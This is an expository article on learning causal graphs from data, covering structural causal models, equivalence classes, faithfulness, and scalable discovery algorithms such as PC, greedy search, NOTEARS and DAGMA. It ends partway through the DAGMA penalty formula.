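# Learning causal graphs from high-dimensional data, and whether learned concepts can serve as their variables

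## Causal graphs, and what observational data can reveal about them

Causal structure learning, also called causal discovery, is the use of statistics and machine learning to infer from data which variables cause which. The data are usually observational, meaning they were recorded without interfering with the system. The result is a causal graph, with one node per variable and an arrow from X to Y wherever X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the variables in the graph.

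Learning a causal graph from data raises two questions. The first is which arrows connect a given set of variables, such as the activity levels of several thousand genes that a biologist has measured. The second is what the variables should be. This question arises when the raw measurements are pixels, sea temperatures at thousands of grid points or numbers inside a neural network, and it can arise even with a familiar quantity such as total cholesterol. Nearly all of the classical theory concerns the first question, and work on the second relies on the same definitions.

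### Structural causal models

The basic object is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the model has four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each variable of interest. The function computes the variable from its background variables (the "noise") and from some of the other variables of interest, called its parents.

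Take four yes-or-no variables for a garden on a given morning: whether it rained (R), whether the sprinkler ran (S), whether the lawn is wet (W) and whether the path beside it is slippery (L). It rains with probability 0.3. The owner runs the sprinkler on half of the dry mornings and on one in ten of the rainy ones. Rain or the sprinkler, or both, make the lawn wet with probability 0.9, and otherwise it stays dry. A wet lawn makes the path slippery with probability 0.8, and nothing else does. With a separate noise term U for each variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equations are:

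- R = 1 if U_R < 0.3
- S = 1 if U_S < 0.5 − 0.4R
- W = 1 if (R = 1 or S = 1) and U_W < 0.9
- L = 1 if W = 1 and U_L < 0.8

The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation. Here, the arrows are R → S, R → W, S → W and W → L. A directed graph with no cycles is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

When the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents only:

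P(R, S, W, L) = P(R) · P(S | R) · P(W | R, S) · P(L | W)

This is the Markov factorisation. A dry morning with the sprinkler on, a wet lawn and a slippery path has probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.252. There is no arrow from R to L, so once we know whether the lawn is wet, rain tells us nothing more about the path. Missing arrows also reduce the number of probabilities needed, here from fifteen for a full table to nine, and the reduction is far larger with many variables. The graph does not show that the sprinkler makes no difference to the lawn on rainy mornings, an independence that holds only in that context.

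An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Someone who switches the sprinkler on regardless of the weather performs do(S = 1). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) models this by replacing the equation for S with the constant 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. The factor P(S | R) drops out of the factorisation, so the morning described above now has probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running should put the chance of rain at 0.03/0.38, about 8%, because the owner seldom runs it in the rain, whereas switching it on by hand leaves the chance of rain at 30%.

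Real interventions often shift a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) distinguishes these soft interventions from hard ones, which do cut the variable off. For example, knocking out a gene is a hard intervention, while a "knockdown", which partly suppresses the gene's expression, is a soft one.

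### Three kinds of causal question

An associational question is "How likely is rain, given that the sprinkler is running?" An interventional question is "How likely is a wet lawn if I turn the sprinkler on?" A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. For example, if the sprinkler ran this morning and the lawn is wet, would the lawn have been wet had the sprinkler stayed off?

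Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug for which the three kinds of question have very different answers. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant people have high blood pressure, no one without the resistance does, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the rest survive. The drug appears effective in the medical records, where 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual question is how many of the people who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug. The answer is only about 2%, so the doctors were prescribing fairly well.

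No trial could measure that last number directly, since nobody can treat the same patient a second time from the start. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general rule that statistics alone cannot answer interventional questions and experiments alone cannot answer retrospective ones. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this rule. For all but a vanishingly small set (measure zero) of structural causal models, knowing every answer at one level does not determine every answer at the next. They add that causal inference from observational data remains possible, because assumptions about the structure can supply part of what the data lack. Structure learning depends on such assumptions throughout.

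### What independence tests can settle

The simplest evidence about arrows comes from conditional independence. With three variables X, Z and Y, and no direct link between X and Y, there are three patterns to consider.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, the joint probability is P(X) · P(Z | X) · P(Y | Z). In a fork, X ← Z → Y, it is P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z). These products are equal because P(X) · P(Z | X) and P(Z) · P(X | Z) both equal P(X, Z). A fork can therefore generate any distribution that a chain can, and so can the reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y. In all three graphs, X and Y are generally dependent but are independent given Z, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the graphs on this basis.

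In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the joint distribution factorises as P(X) · P(Y) · P(Z | X, Y), so X and Y are independent but generally become dependent given Z. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but once the bell has rung, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 2/3, and learning that the second shows tails raises it to 1. Chains and forks do not produce this pattern, so finding it in data is evidence that both arrows point to Z.

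For larger graphs, a rule called d-separation combines these cases. Given a set of variables to condition on, a path between two variables is open if every collider on the path is in the set or has a descendant in the set, and no other variable on the path is in the set. If no path is open, the graph implies that the two variables are independent given the set.

A Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, derived a graphical test for equivalence, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the modern statement: two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when their skeletons match and their v-structures do too. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. Algorithms commonly output the class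 as one partly directed graph, called a CPDAG, in which an edge has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every member of the class.

In the garden example, observational data cannot determine the direction of any edge. Rain and the sprinkler both point into the wet lawn, but an arrow also joins them to each other, so they form no v-structure, and there is none elsewhere in the graph. The CPDAG therefore has four edges and no arrowheads. Eight graphs fit the independences equally well, and in two of them the slippery path makes the lawn wet. A single experiment, drying the path by hand and checking whether the lawn is still wet, would rule out those two.

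The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes. The largest class on n variables contains all n! graphs in which every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, but most classes are much smaller. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) cites enumerations that put the average below four members for small graphs. This average is a poor guide to practice because almost all DAGs are dense, while the graphs that scientists expect to find are sparse.

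### The usual assumptions

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four standard assumptions for inferring a causal graph from a list of independences. The causal Markov condition is that every d-separation in the true graph appears as an independence in the distribution. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation. The other two are that there are no hidden common causes and that the graph has no cycles. Given all four and unlimited data, many algorithms provably recover the right equivalence class. With finite data, the statistical tests must also give correct results, and Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, consider this the most fragile requirement in practice. A test that wrongly finds dependence leaves a false edge in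 the graph, while one that misses a real dependence deletes a true edge, which can then cause the algorithm to give other edges the wrong direction.

**Faithfulness** fails when effects cancel. The standard example, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) takes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow, concerns birth control pills and thrombosis. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly. It also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Suppose the relations are linear:

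- pregnancy = −0.5 × pill + noise
- thrombosis = 0.2 × pill + 0.4 × pregnancy + noise

The pill's direct effect on thrombosis is 0.2 and its effect through pregnancy is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the total is zero. Pill and thrombosis are therefore independent in the data, although the pill causes thrombosis along two routes. They become dependent when we condition on pregnancy, which is the pattern a collider produces. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, with thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy, and it could not detect the error from the independences.

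Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of cancelling exactly. Mazaheri and colleagues question whether this settles the matter, because near-cancellations are common and cannot be distinguished from exact ones using finite samples. Even a three-variable linear model can produce them in several ways. If its coefficients are a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃, the covariance of the first and third variables vanishes when a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0, and *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) points out that the first two variables become independent given the third when a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃. As graphs grow, these conditions multiply until much of the space of possible coefficients lies close to a violation of faithfulness.

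Their other reason is that many real systems cancel effects by design. A gene A may act on gene C directly and also through a gene B that compensates, so that C stays stable when A changes. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) makes a similar case for control systems. With a good thermostat, for example, the heating offsets the cold outside so well that room temperature barely correlates with the heating or the outdoor temperature. This objection seems the stronger of the two because it applies no matter how much data one has. Mazaheri and colleagues propose looking for edges with hard interventions first. Holding B fixed while changing A exposes A's direct effect on C, which B's compensation had masked.

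**Hidden common causes** create a different problem. Park and Lee describe a clinic in which age affects both the choice of treatment and recovery. In one version of the example, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover, and treatment 1 to everyone else, 37.5% of whom recover. If the whole population received the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1. An analyst whose records omit age would wrongly conclude that treatment 1 is better.

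A hidden cause can also mask an effect completely. In a construction by Bareinboim and colleagues, two unrecorded coin tosses determine whether each patient takes a treatment and whether they recover. Patients take the treatment if the coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also make patients with tails and then heads recover, but they never take it because their coins do not match. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are independent. If everybody took the treatment, three quarters would recover.

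Averin and colleagues describe an algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, that allows for hidden causes but marks the ends of some edges as undetermined. Jahn and colleagues prove that when graphs may include hidden common causes, the expected size of an equivalence class is exponential in the square of the number of variables, and graphs in the same class can differ even in which variables share an edge. For graphs that may include cycles but not hidden causes, the expected size is at least exponential in the number of variables.

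**Sparsity**, the assumption that each variable has few direct causes, mainly makes the problem manageable. A full probability table for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a graph with at most three parents per variable needs no more than 160. Sparse graphs also let an algorithm condition on small sets of variables, which makes its tests more reliable. But they leave more arrows undetermined. An arrow from v to w is reversible, meaning that flipping it keeps the graph in the same equivalence class, exactly when v and w have the same parents apart from v itself. In a sparse graph, many variables have a single parent that has no parents of its own, and the arrow from that parent is reversible. If k reversible arrows share no endpoints, they can be flipped in any combination, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members. Jahn and colleagues use this argument to show that the expected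 size of the class grows exponentially with the number of variables when the average number of neighbours stays constant.

### The number of possible graphs

Even with a perfect criterion for choosing among graphs, we would still have to find the best one. Two variables can have no arrow between them or an arrow in either direction, which gives three graphs. Three variables form three pairs with three options each, which gives 27 arrangements. Two of these form a cycle, leaving 25 graphs. The other counts come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* covers all graphs, and OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes* (2026) covers graphs with at most three parents per variable.

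| Variables | All possible graphs | At most three parents each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 26,566 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to check every graph on ten variables. Limiting each variable to three parents cuts this to one year, but the limit is not enough when there are many more variables. The growth formula in *Uniform random generation of large acyclic digraphs* (2012) contains the factor 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2, which is about 10⁵⁷ for 20 variables. Sparsity therefore cannot make it feasible to list the candidates, and an algorithm has to use it in some other way.

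Learning a causal graph from data is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, note that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the order of the variables. If we know an order in which causes always precede their effects, every edge must point from an earlier variable to a later one, and in the simplest case we can find the edges by regressing each variable on those before it. A complete order is rarely known in practice, but partial orders are more common. For example, biologists often know which genes regulate others and which are only targets.

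### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network comes with no list of meaningful variables. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It does this for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Single entries of the vector often have no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions, subspaces or learned coordinates of the activations that they propose as units of analysis. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace and leave its meaning, if any, to be established by further evidence. One tool for finding features without labels is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network trained to approximate each activation as closely as possible by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. Success yields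 a compact description of the activations, but does not show that this description is the only good one or that its features play any causal role in the network.

The three kinds of causal question also apply to neural networks. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Whether a feature predicts refusal is an associational question, and whether overwriting the feature changes how often the model refuses is an interventional one. A counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences. Unlike a doctor with a patient, a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt, but Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims about networks as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Common causes are a problem in networks too, since a feature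 may predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer drives both.

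## Searching for a sparse graph among thousands of variables

Checking every possible graph is infeasible beyond about ten variables, so practical algorithms change a single graph step by step. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes the edges that independence tests rule out. Greedy equivalence search starts with no edges and adds the edge that most improves a score at each step. Both return a Markov equivalence class, and both depend on the true graph being sparse.

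### The PC algorithm on five variables

In the garden example, suppose a timer now runs the sprinkler regardless of the weather. A fifth variable is whether a neighbour carries an umbrella, which depends only on rain. The true arrows are rain → lawn, sprinkler → lawn, lawn → path and rain → umbrella. We assume for now that every independence test is correct.

The algorithm begins with all ten possible edges. It tests each pair of variables without conditioning on anything, then retests the pairs that are still joined, conditioning on one other variable, then on two, and so on. It chooses the conditioning variables from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. When a pair tests as independent, the algorithm deletes the edge between them and records the conditioning set.

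| Conditioning variables | Edges deleted | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | rain–sprinkler, sprinkler–umbrella | 8 |
| One | rain–path and sprinkler–path (given lawn), lawn–umbrella and path–umbrella (given rain) | 4 |
| Two | none | 4 |

The search stops here, because conditioning on three variables would require a variable with at least four neighbours, and the lawn has only three.

The next step finds the colliders. Rain and the sprinkler have no edge between them but share a neighbour, the lawn. They were independent without conditioning on the lawn, which would not happen if the lawn were the middle of a chain or fork. Both edges therefore get an arrowhead at the lawn. Rain and the path also share this neighbour, but they became independent only given the lawn, so it is not a collider between them.

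These results also settle the direction of the edge between lawn and path. It must point to the path, since the opposite arrow would create a collider that the tests have excluded. Two further rules direct edges whose reversal would lead to a cycle or a new collider. No rule applies to the edge between rain and umbrella, which stays undirected because the independences are consistent with either direction.

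### The number of tests

Testing whether every pair of variables is independent given every subset of the others would take 80 tests for five variables and more than 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand. In *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs With the PC-Algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann show that the PC algorithm needs fewer tests when the true graph is sparse. If no variable has more than q neighbours in that graph, and the tests are correct, the algorithm never conditions on more than q variables. With p variables, it then runs at most on the order of p^(q+2) tests, which is polynomial in p for a fixed q.

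That bound is still large, at about 250 billion tests for 1,000 variables and conditioning sets of up to two variables. The actual number is usually far smaller because most edges disappear early. Suppose the first round, with 499,500 tests, leaves each variable with 20 neighbours. The second round then needs at most 38 tests for each of the 10,000 remaining edges, or 380,000 in total. If that round leaves five neighbours each, the third needs at most 30,000 tests. If the third round leaves three neighbours each, the search ends after about 910,000 tests. Kalisch and Bühlmann report that the algorithm can often handle variables with as many as 30 neighbours, although the worst case is manageable only up to about three.

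When a test makes a mistake, the algorithm can later delete an edge it wrongly kept, but it never restores one it wrongly deleted. At a 1% significance level, about 5,000 of half a million unrelated pairs would keep their edges after the first round by chance, though later rounds may delete them. A true edge has to survive every test, and edges that represent weak effects are the most likely to be lost. For Gaussian data, the test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after adjusting for the conditioning variables. With 100 samples, two conditioning variables and a 1% level, the algorithm deletes any edge whose estimated partial correlation is below about 0.26 in magnitude.

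Wrongly deleting edges can also lead to wrong directions for the remaining ones, so Kalisch and Bühlmann consider the skeleton a more realistic target than the full equivalence class when there are few samples.

### More variables than samples

It may seem that a method running so many fallible tests could not work with more variables than samples. Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that it can, provided that four conditions hold as the number of samples n grows:

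- The samples are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution that is faithful to a DAG.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The power can be as large as one likes.
- The largest number of neighbours grows more slowly than n, at most in proportion to n^(1−b) for some b between 0 and 1.
- Partial correlations that are not zero stay above a limit that shrinks no faster than n^(−d), with d less than b/2, and none comes arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

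The probability that the algorithm returns exactly the right equivalence class then tends to 1, and the probability of an error shrinks like exp(−C·n^(1−2d)) for some constant C. The proof adds up the chances of error over all possible tests. Each chance falls exponentially with the sample size, which outweighs the growth in the number of tests.

The fourth condition is the most demanding because it rules out near-cancellations as well as exact ones. The right significance level also depends on the smallest partial correlation, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem concerns a limit, so it does not establish whether 100 samples are enough for a particular set of 5,000 genes.

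### Greedy equivalence search

Greedy equivalence search replaces the tests with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The usual choice for continuous data is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016), in *A million variables and more*, write the score of a variable y with a set of parents X as

BIC(X, y) = 2L − c·k·ln n

where L is the log likelihood of a linear regression of y on X, k is the number of parents plus one, n is the number of samples, and c adjusts the strength of the penalty. The score of a graph is the sum over its variables, so adding one arrow changes only one term. With 1,000 samples and c = 4, a new parent raises the score only if it reduces the unexplained variance of y by at least 2.7%, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.17.

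The search moves between equivalence classes. In the forward phase, it scores every possible one-edge addition, makes the one that improves the score most, and repeats until no addition improves it. In the backward phase, it removes edges in the same way. The search finds the right class if there are unlimited data, no hidden common causes and no cycles, but with finite data it may not find the best-scoring graph.

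Kalisch and Bühlmann compared PC with greedy search on simulated graphs with ten variables and 50 samples. Greedy search found 85% of the true edges and PC only 57%, but 91% of the edges that PC reported were correct, against 71% for greedy search. On graphs with dozens of variables, the greedy search implementation they used could not finish within a day, while PC took seconds.

The fast version by Ramsey and colleagues largely removed that obstacle. It stores earlier scores, recalculates only those that a new edge could affect, and spreads the scoring over many processors. It can also skip uncorrelated pairs of variables, but this assumes a limited form of faithfulness and misses an edge when two effects cancel. In *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables*, Ramsey (2015) found that the first step, scoring every pair, takes most of the time on sparse graphs. A million variables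 form about 500 billion pairs.

For the run with a million variables, Ramsey and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples from a random graph with a million edges, linear effects and Gaussian noise. They also applied the algorithm to real brain scans, which divided the cortex into 51,000 small volumes called voxels. The table gives some of their simulation results, all with 1,000 samples and 120 processors.

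| Variables | True edges | Type of data | True edges found | Reported edges that were correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | continuous | 94.6% | 99.8% | 54 seconds |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | continuous | 86.7% | 99.8% | 3.4 minutes |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | three categories | 45.9% | 99.97% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | continuous | 94.8% | 93.9% | 11 hours |

In the largest run, about 62,000 of the reported edges were false, and 83% of the reported arrowheads were correct. This is impressive for 1,000 samples, but the simulation's design made the task easier. Every direct effect had a coefficient with an absolute value between 0.5 and 1.5, so even the weakest, acting alone, would produce a correlation of about 0.45. There were no hidden causes, and each variable had two neighbours on average. The results from brain scans can't be checked in the same way, because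 nobody knows the true causal graph of the cortex.

### Dense graphs and hubs

A sparse graph may also be a poor fit for the brain. The Center for Causal Discovery (2016), where Ramsey did this work, described voxel-level scan data as "presumably very dense". A later review, *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, warns that the fast search is slower and less accurate on densely connected networks. *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score* (Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning algorithms generally struggle with even hundreds of variables if these are highly connected. The method it introduces searches over orderings of the variables instead.

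A graph that is sparse on average can still contain hubs, which are variables with very many neighbours. Gene networks often do, since one gene may regulate hundreds of others. For each edge of a hub with 100 neighbours, PC may have to test 156,849 conditioning sets of size three, compared with 969 for a variable with 20 neighbours. Ramsey expected hubs to lower the practical limit of the fast greedy search to 300,000 or 400,000 variables, and found that the search works fairly well as long as the edges point away from the hubs.

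*Causal Discovery over High-Dimensional Structured Hypothesis Spaces with Causal Graph Partitioning* (Shah, DePavia and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a standard greedy search on two kinds of simulated graph, each with 10,000 variables and about 10,000 edges. The search took 12 minutes when the variables formed a hundred small communities. When large hubs were connected to one another, it took 25 hours, though on a different machine.

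### Splitting the variables and merging the results

One way to reduce such run times is to divide the variables into subsets, learn a graph on each in parallel, and merge the results. But a common cause left out of a subset becomes a hidden cause of the variables inside it. If rain is in one subset and the lawn and the umbrella are in another, those two will appear to be directly linked.

**Causal graph partitioning**, the method of Shah and colleagues, starts from a "superstructure", an undirected graph that contains every true edge and perhaps some false ones. It might come from biological knowledge or from a first pass with PC. The method cuts this graph into separate communities, then expands each community to include all its members' neighbours. It learns a graph on each of these overlapping subsets and keeps an edge only if it appears in the learned graph for every subset that contains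 both variables.

This works because each variable shares at least one subset with all of its true parents. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, so a false edge disappears in that subset and the merge removes it. Shah and colleagues prove that the result is the correct equivalence class if the data are unlimited, the superstructure misses no true edge, and the algorithm used on the subsets allows for hidden causes.

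Tests with finite data covered up to 10,000 variables. On the graph with large hubs, partitioning cut greedy search from 25 hours to 12 but raised the number of missing or false edges from 333 to 987. Using a hundred subsets cut the time to two hours, with about 2,500 errors. On a simulated network of 2,332 genes modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*, the share of true edges found fell from 86% to 70% with partitioning. These tests also used an artificial superstructure, which a biologist would not have.

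The guarantee gives little guidance about which algorithm to use on the subsets. On the graph of a hundred communities, which has some 10,000 edges, Shah and colleagues tried an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, as the theorem requires. It made about 9,900 errors, while greedy search, which doesn't meet that requirement, made about 1,550.

**DCILP** (Dong, Sebag and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, creates one small problem for every variable. It first estimates each variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Rain's blanket is the lawn, the umbrella and the sprinkler. A variable is independent of all the others given its blanket. The method then learns a graph on each variable and its blanket but keeps only the edges that touch the central variable, because hidden causes are more likely to distort the other edges.

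Each possible edge therefore has two local results, one from each end, and they may conflict. To reconcile them, Dong and colleagues use an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns here are yes-or-no choices about arrows and colliders. The solver looks for the graph that agrees best with the local results while satisfying rules such as "two variables in each other's blankets must share either an edge or a child". If the blankets are correct, the true graph satisfies all of these rules, but the solver is not guaranteed to select it. The output may even contain cycles of three or more variables.

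Dong and colleagues tested DCILP on graphs with up to 1,600 variables. With 1,000 variables and about as many edges, DCILP took 328 seconds and made 79 errors using greedy search for the local problems, while greedy search on the whole graph took 629 seconds and made 1,522 errors. They attribute part of this gap to greedy search leaving some edges undirected. When DCILP instead used DAGMA, which fits a graph by gradient descent, it was much faster but less accurate than DAGMA on the whole graph. It took 273 seconds and made 46 errors, compared with 8,554 seconds and about 3 errors. DCILP also ran on up to 400 processor cores, while the methods it was compared with ran on one.

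**VISTA** also uses Markov blankets but merges by voting. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration*, count how many local graphs contain X → Y (A) and how many contain the reverse (B). With m = A + B, the score of X → Y is

(1 − e^(−λm)) · A/m

The first factor reduces the score of edges with few votes. After breaking any cycles, the method keeps edges that score at least t. In the main experiments, λ is 0.5 and t is 0.7, so an edge with two unanimous votes scores 0.63 and is dropped, while one with three scores 0.78 and is kept.

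This threshold can remove correct edges from very sparse graphs. In the garden, rain and the lawn appear together in three local problems, their own two and the sprinkler's. Rain and the umbrella appear together in only two, as do the lawn and the path, so VISTA would discard both of those edges even if every local graph were perfect. The simulated graphs were denser, averaging three or five outgoing arrows per variable, so many of their edges could receive more votes.

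Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of any error approaches zero as graphs grow, but the proof assumes that the votes are independent, although they all come from the same data. It also requires the number of votes per edge to grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, a condition that sparse graphs may not meet. Their largest simulated graphs had 300 variables. With 100 variables, VISTA reduced the share of false edges from 61% to 23% for one gradient-based method and from 21% to 8% for another. On measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, the most accurate combination reported no false edges but found only 5 of the 17 accepted edges.

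None of these three methods has scaled to anywhere near the million variables that the fast greedy search handled. Their tests suggest that splitting saves time on difficult graphs, but whether it reduces accuracy depends heavily on the algorithm that learns the pieces.

### Hidden causes and selected samples

A faster search doesn't correct for unmeasured causes. Ramsey and colleagues note that greedy equivalence search systematically adds extra edges when such causes exist. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, describe how both this and selection bias can occur with gene data.

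Suppose biologists grow cells over many generations before measuring three genes, A, B and C, none of which affects another. A and B both influence how well a cell survives, and the fastest-growing cells come to dominate the sample. Survival is a collider, and selecting the survivors conditions on it, so A and B become dependent. An unmeasured regulator acts on both B and C, so they are dependent too. An algorithm that ignores the selection and the regulator could report that A causes B, which causes C.

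Fast Causal Inference and the algorithms based on it allow for hidden causes and selection, but learning a whole graph this way takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues instead learn only the part of the graph around one chosen variable. They prove that, under standard assumptions, their method finds the same direct causes and effects of that variable as a search of the whole graph could.

### Identifying every arrow from non-Gaussian noise

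The algorithms described so far leave the direction of some arrows undetermined because they rely on independences or on scores that treat equivalent graphs alike. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) showed that the full causal model can be estimated from observational data if the relations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes.

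Suppose X and E are the results of two fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and Y = 2X + E. If we regress Y on X, the remainder is E, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the best slope is 0.4, and the remainder is uncorrelated with Y but completely determined by it. For example, the remainder is −0.2 when Y is 3 and 0.6 when Y is 1. Only the true direction leaves an independent remainder here, but both directions would if X and E were Gaussian, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent.

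Earlier methods based on this idea adjust for more and more variables as they go, which becomes impossible when there are more variables than samples. Wang and Drton (2018), in *High-Dimensional Causal Discovery Under non-Gaussianity*, solve this with a test that needs only averages of powers of the data. To ask whether X could be the cause of Y, they calculate

τ = E(X^(K−1)·Y) · E(X²) − E(X^K) · E(XY)

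where E( ) denotes an average and K is usually 4. If X causes Y and nothing confounds them, τ is zero. In the coin example it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. With the roles of X and Y exchanged, it is 14 × 5 − 41 × 2 = −12.

The algorithm uses this test to find a variable whose parents have all been placed in the causal order, places it next, and repeats. At each step it adjusts only for small sets of variables already placed. Wang and Drton prove that this recovers the exact graph even when the variables outnumber the samples, if the relations are linear, no variable has too many parents, and there are no hidden common causes. The noise must also have a log-concave distribution (roughly, one with a single peak and no heavy tails) and be measurably non-Gaussian.

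Wang and Drton's result limits the number of parents each variable has, which is an easier condition to meet than the limit on all neighbours in Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem. A gene that regulates hundreds of others may still have few parents, so Wang and Drton's result allows hubs of this kind.

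## Graphs fitted by gradient descent or by a pre-trained network, and their test on gene data

PC and greedy search build a graph by deciding on one edge at a time. A method published in 2018 represents the whole graph as a table of numbers and adjusts them all at once by gradient descent, the technique used to train neural networks. More recent methods train a neural network on simulated datasets, and the network can then produce a graph for new data in about a second. Both approaches have achieved high accuracy on simulated data. Experiments in which biologists suppress one gene at a time are a harder test.

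### NOTEARS and DAGMA

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced the first of these methods, NOTEARS. It describes a linear model of d variables by a matrix W, whose entry w_ij is the direct effect of variable i on variable j, or zero if there is no arrow. Given a data table X with n samples, NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

(1/2n) · ‖X − XW‖² + λ · Σ|w_ij|

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents. The second favours sparse graphs by penalising every nonzero effect.

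Without a further condition, two correlated variables would simply predict each other, which creates a cycle. But "no cycles" is a yes-or-no condition, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function that is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The exponential of a matrix A is the sum I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of Aᵏ is a sum over the routes that return to their starting point after k arrows. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace, which equals d, and h is zero. Each cycle adds a positive amount to h.

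Suppose X affects Y with coefficient a, and Y affects X with coefficient b. Then W∘W has the rows (0, a²) and (b², 0). Its square has a²b² in both diagonal positions, while its odd powers have only zeros there. Therefore

h = 2 · (a²b²/2! + a⁴b⁴/4! + …) = 2 cosh(ab) − 2

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is about 0.26. It shrinks smoothly as b approaches zero and reaches zero only when one of the two arrows is absent.

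NOTEARS adds a penalty based on h to the error, tightens it over several rounds until h is nearly zero, and then deletes the weakest edges. It takes about 50 lines of Python, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. It may also return a graph that is better than similar graphs but not the best overall, although Zheng and colleagues found scores close to the exact optimum on ten-variable graphs. In simulations with up to 100 variables, fast greedy search was competitive with NOTEARS on sparse graphs but clearly less accurate on denser graphs with hubs.

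NOTEARS had no such advantage on real data. Zheng and colleagues tested it on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists accept a network of 20 edges. Counting missing, extra and reversed edges, NOTEARS and greedy search each made 22 errors, two more than a graph with no edges would have made.

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, proposed a different penalty:

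h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d · log s

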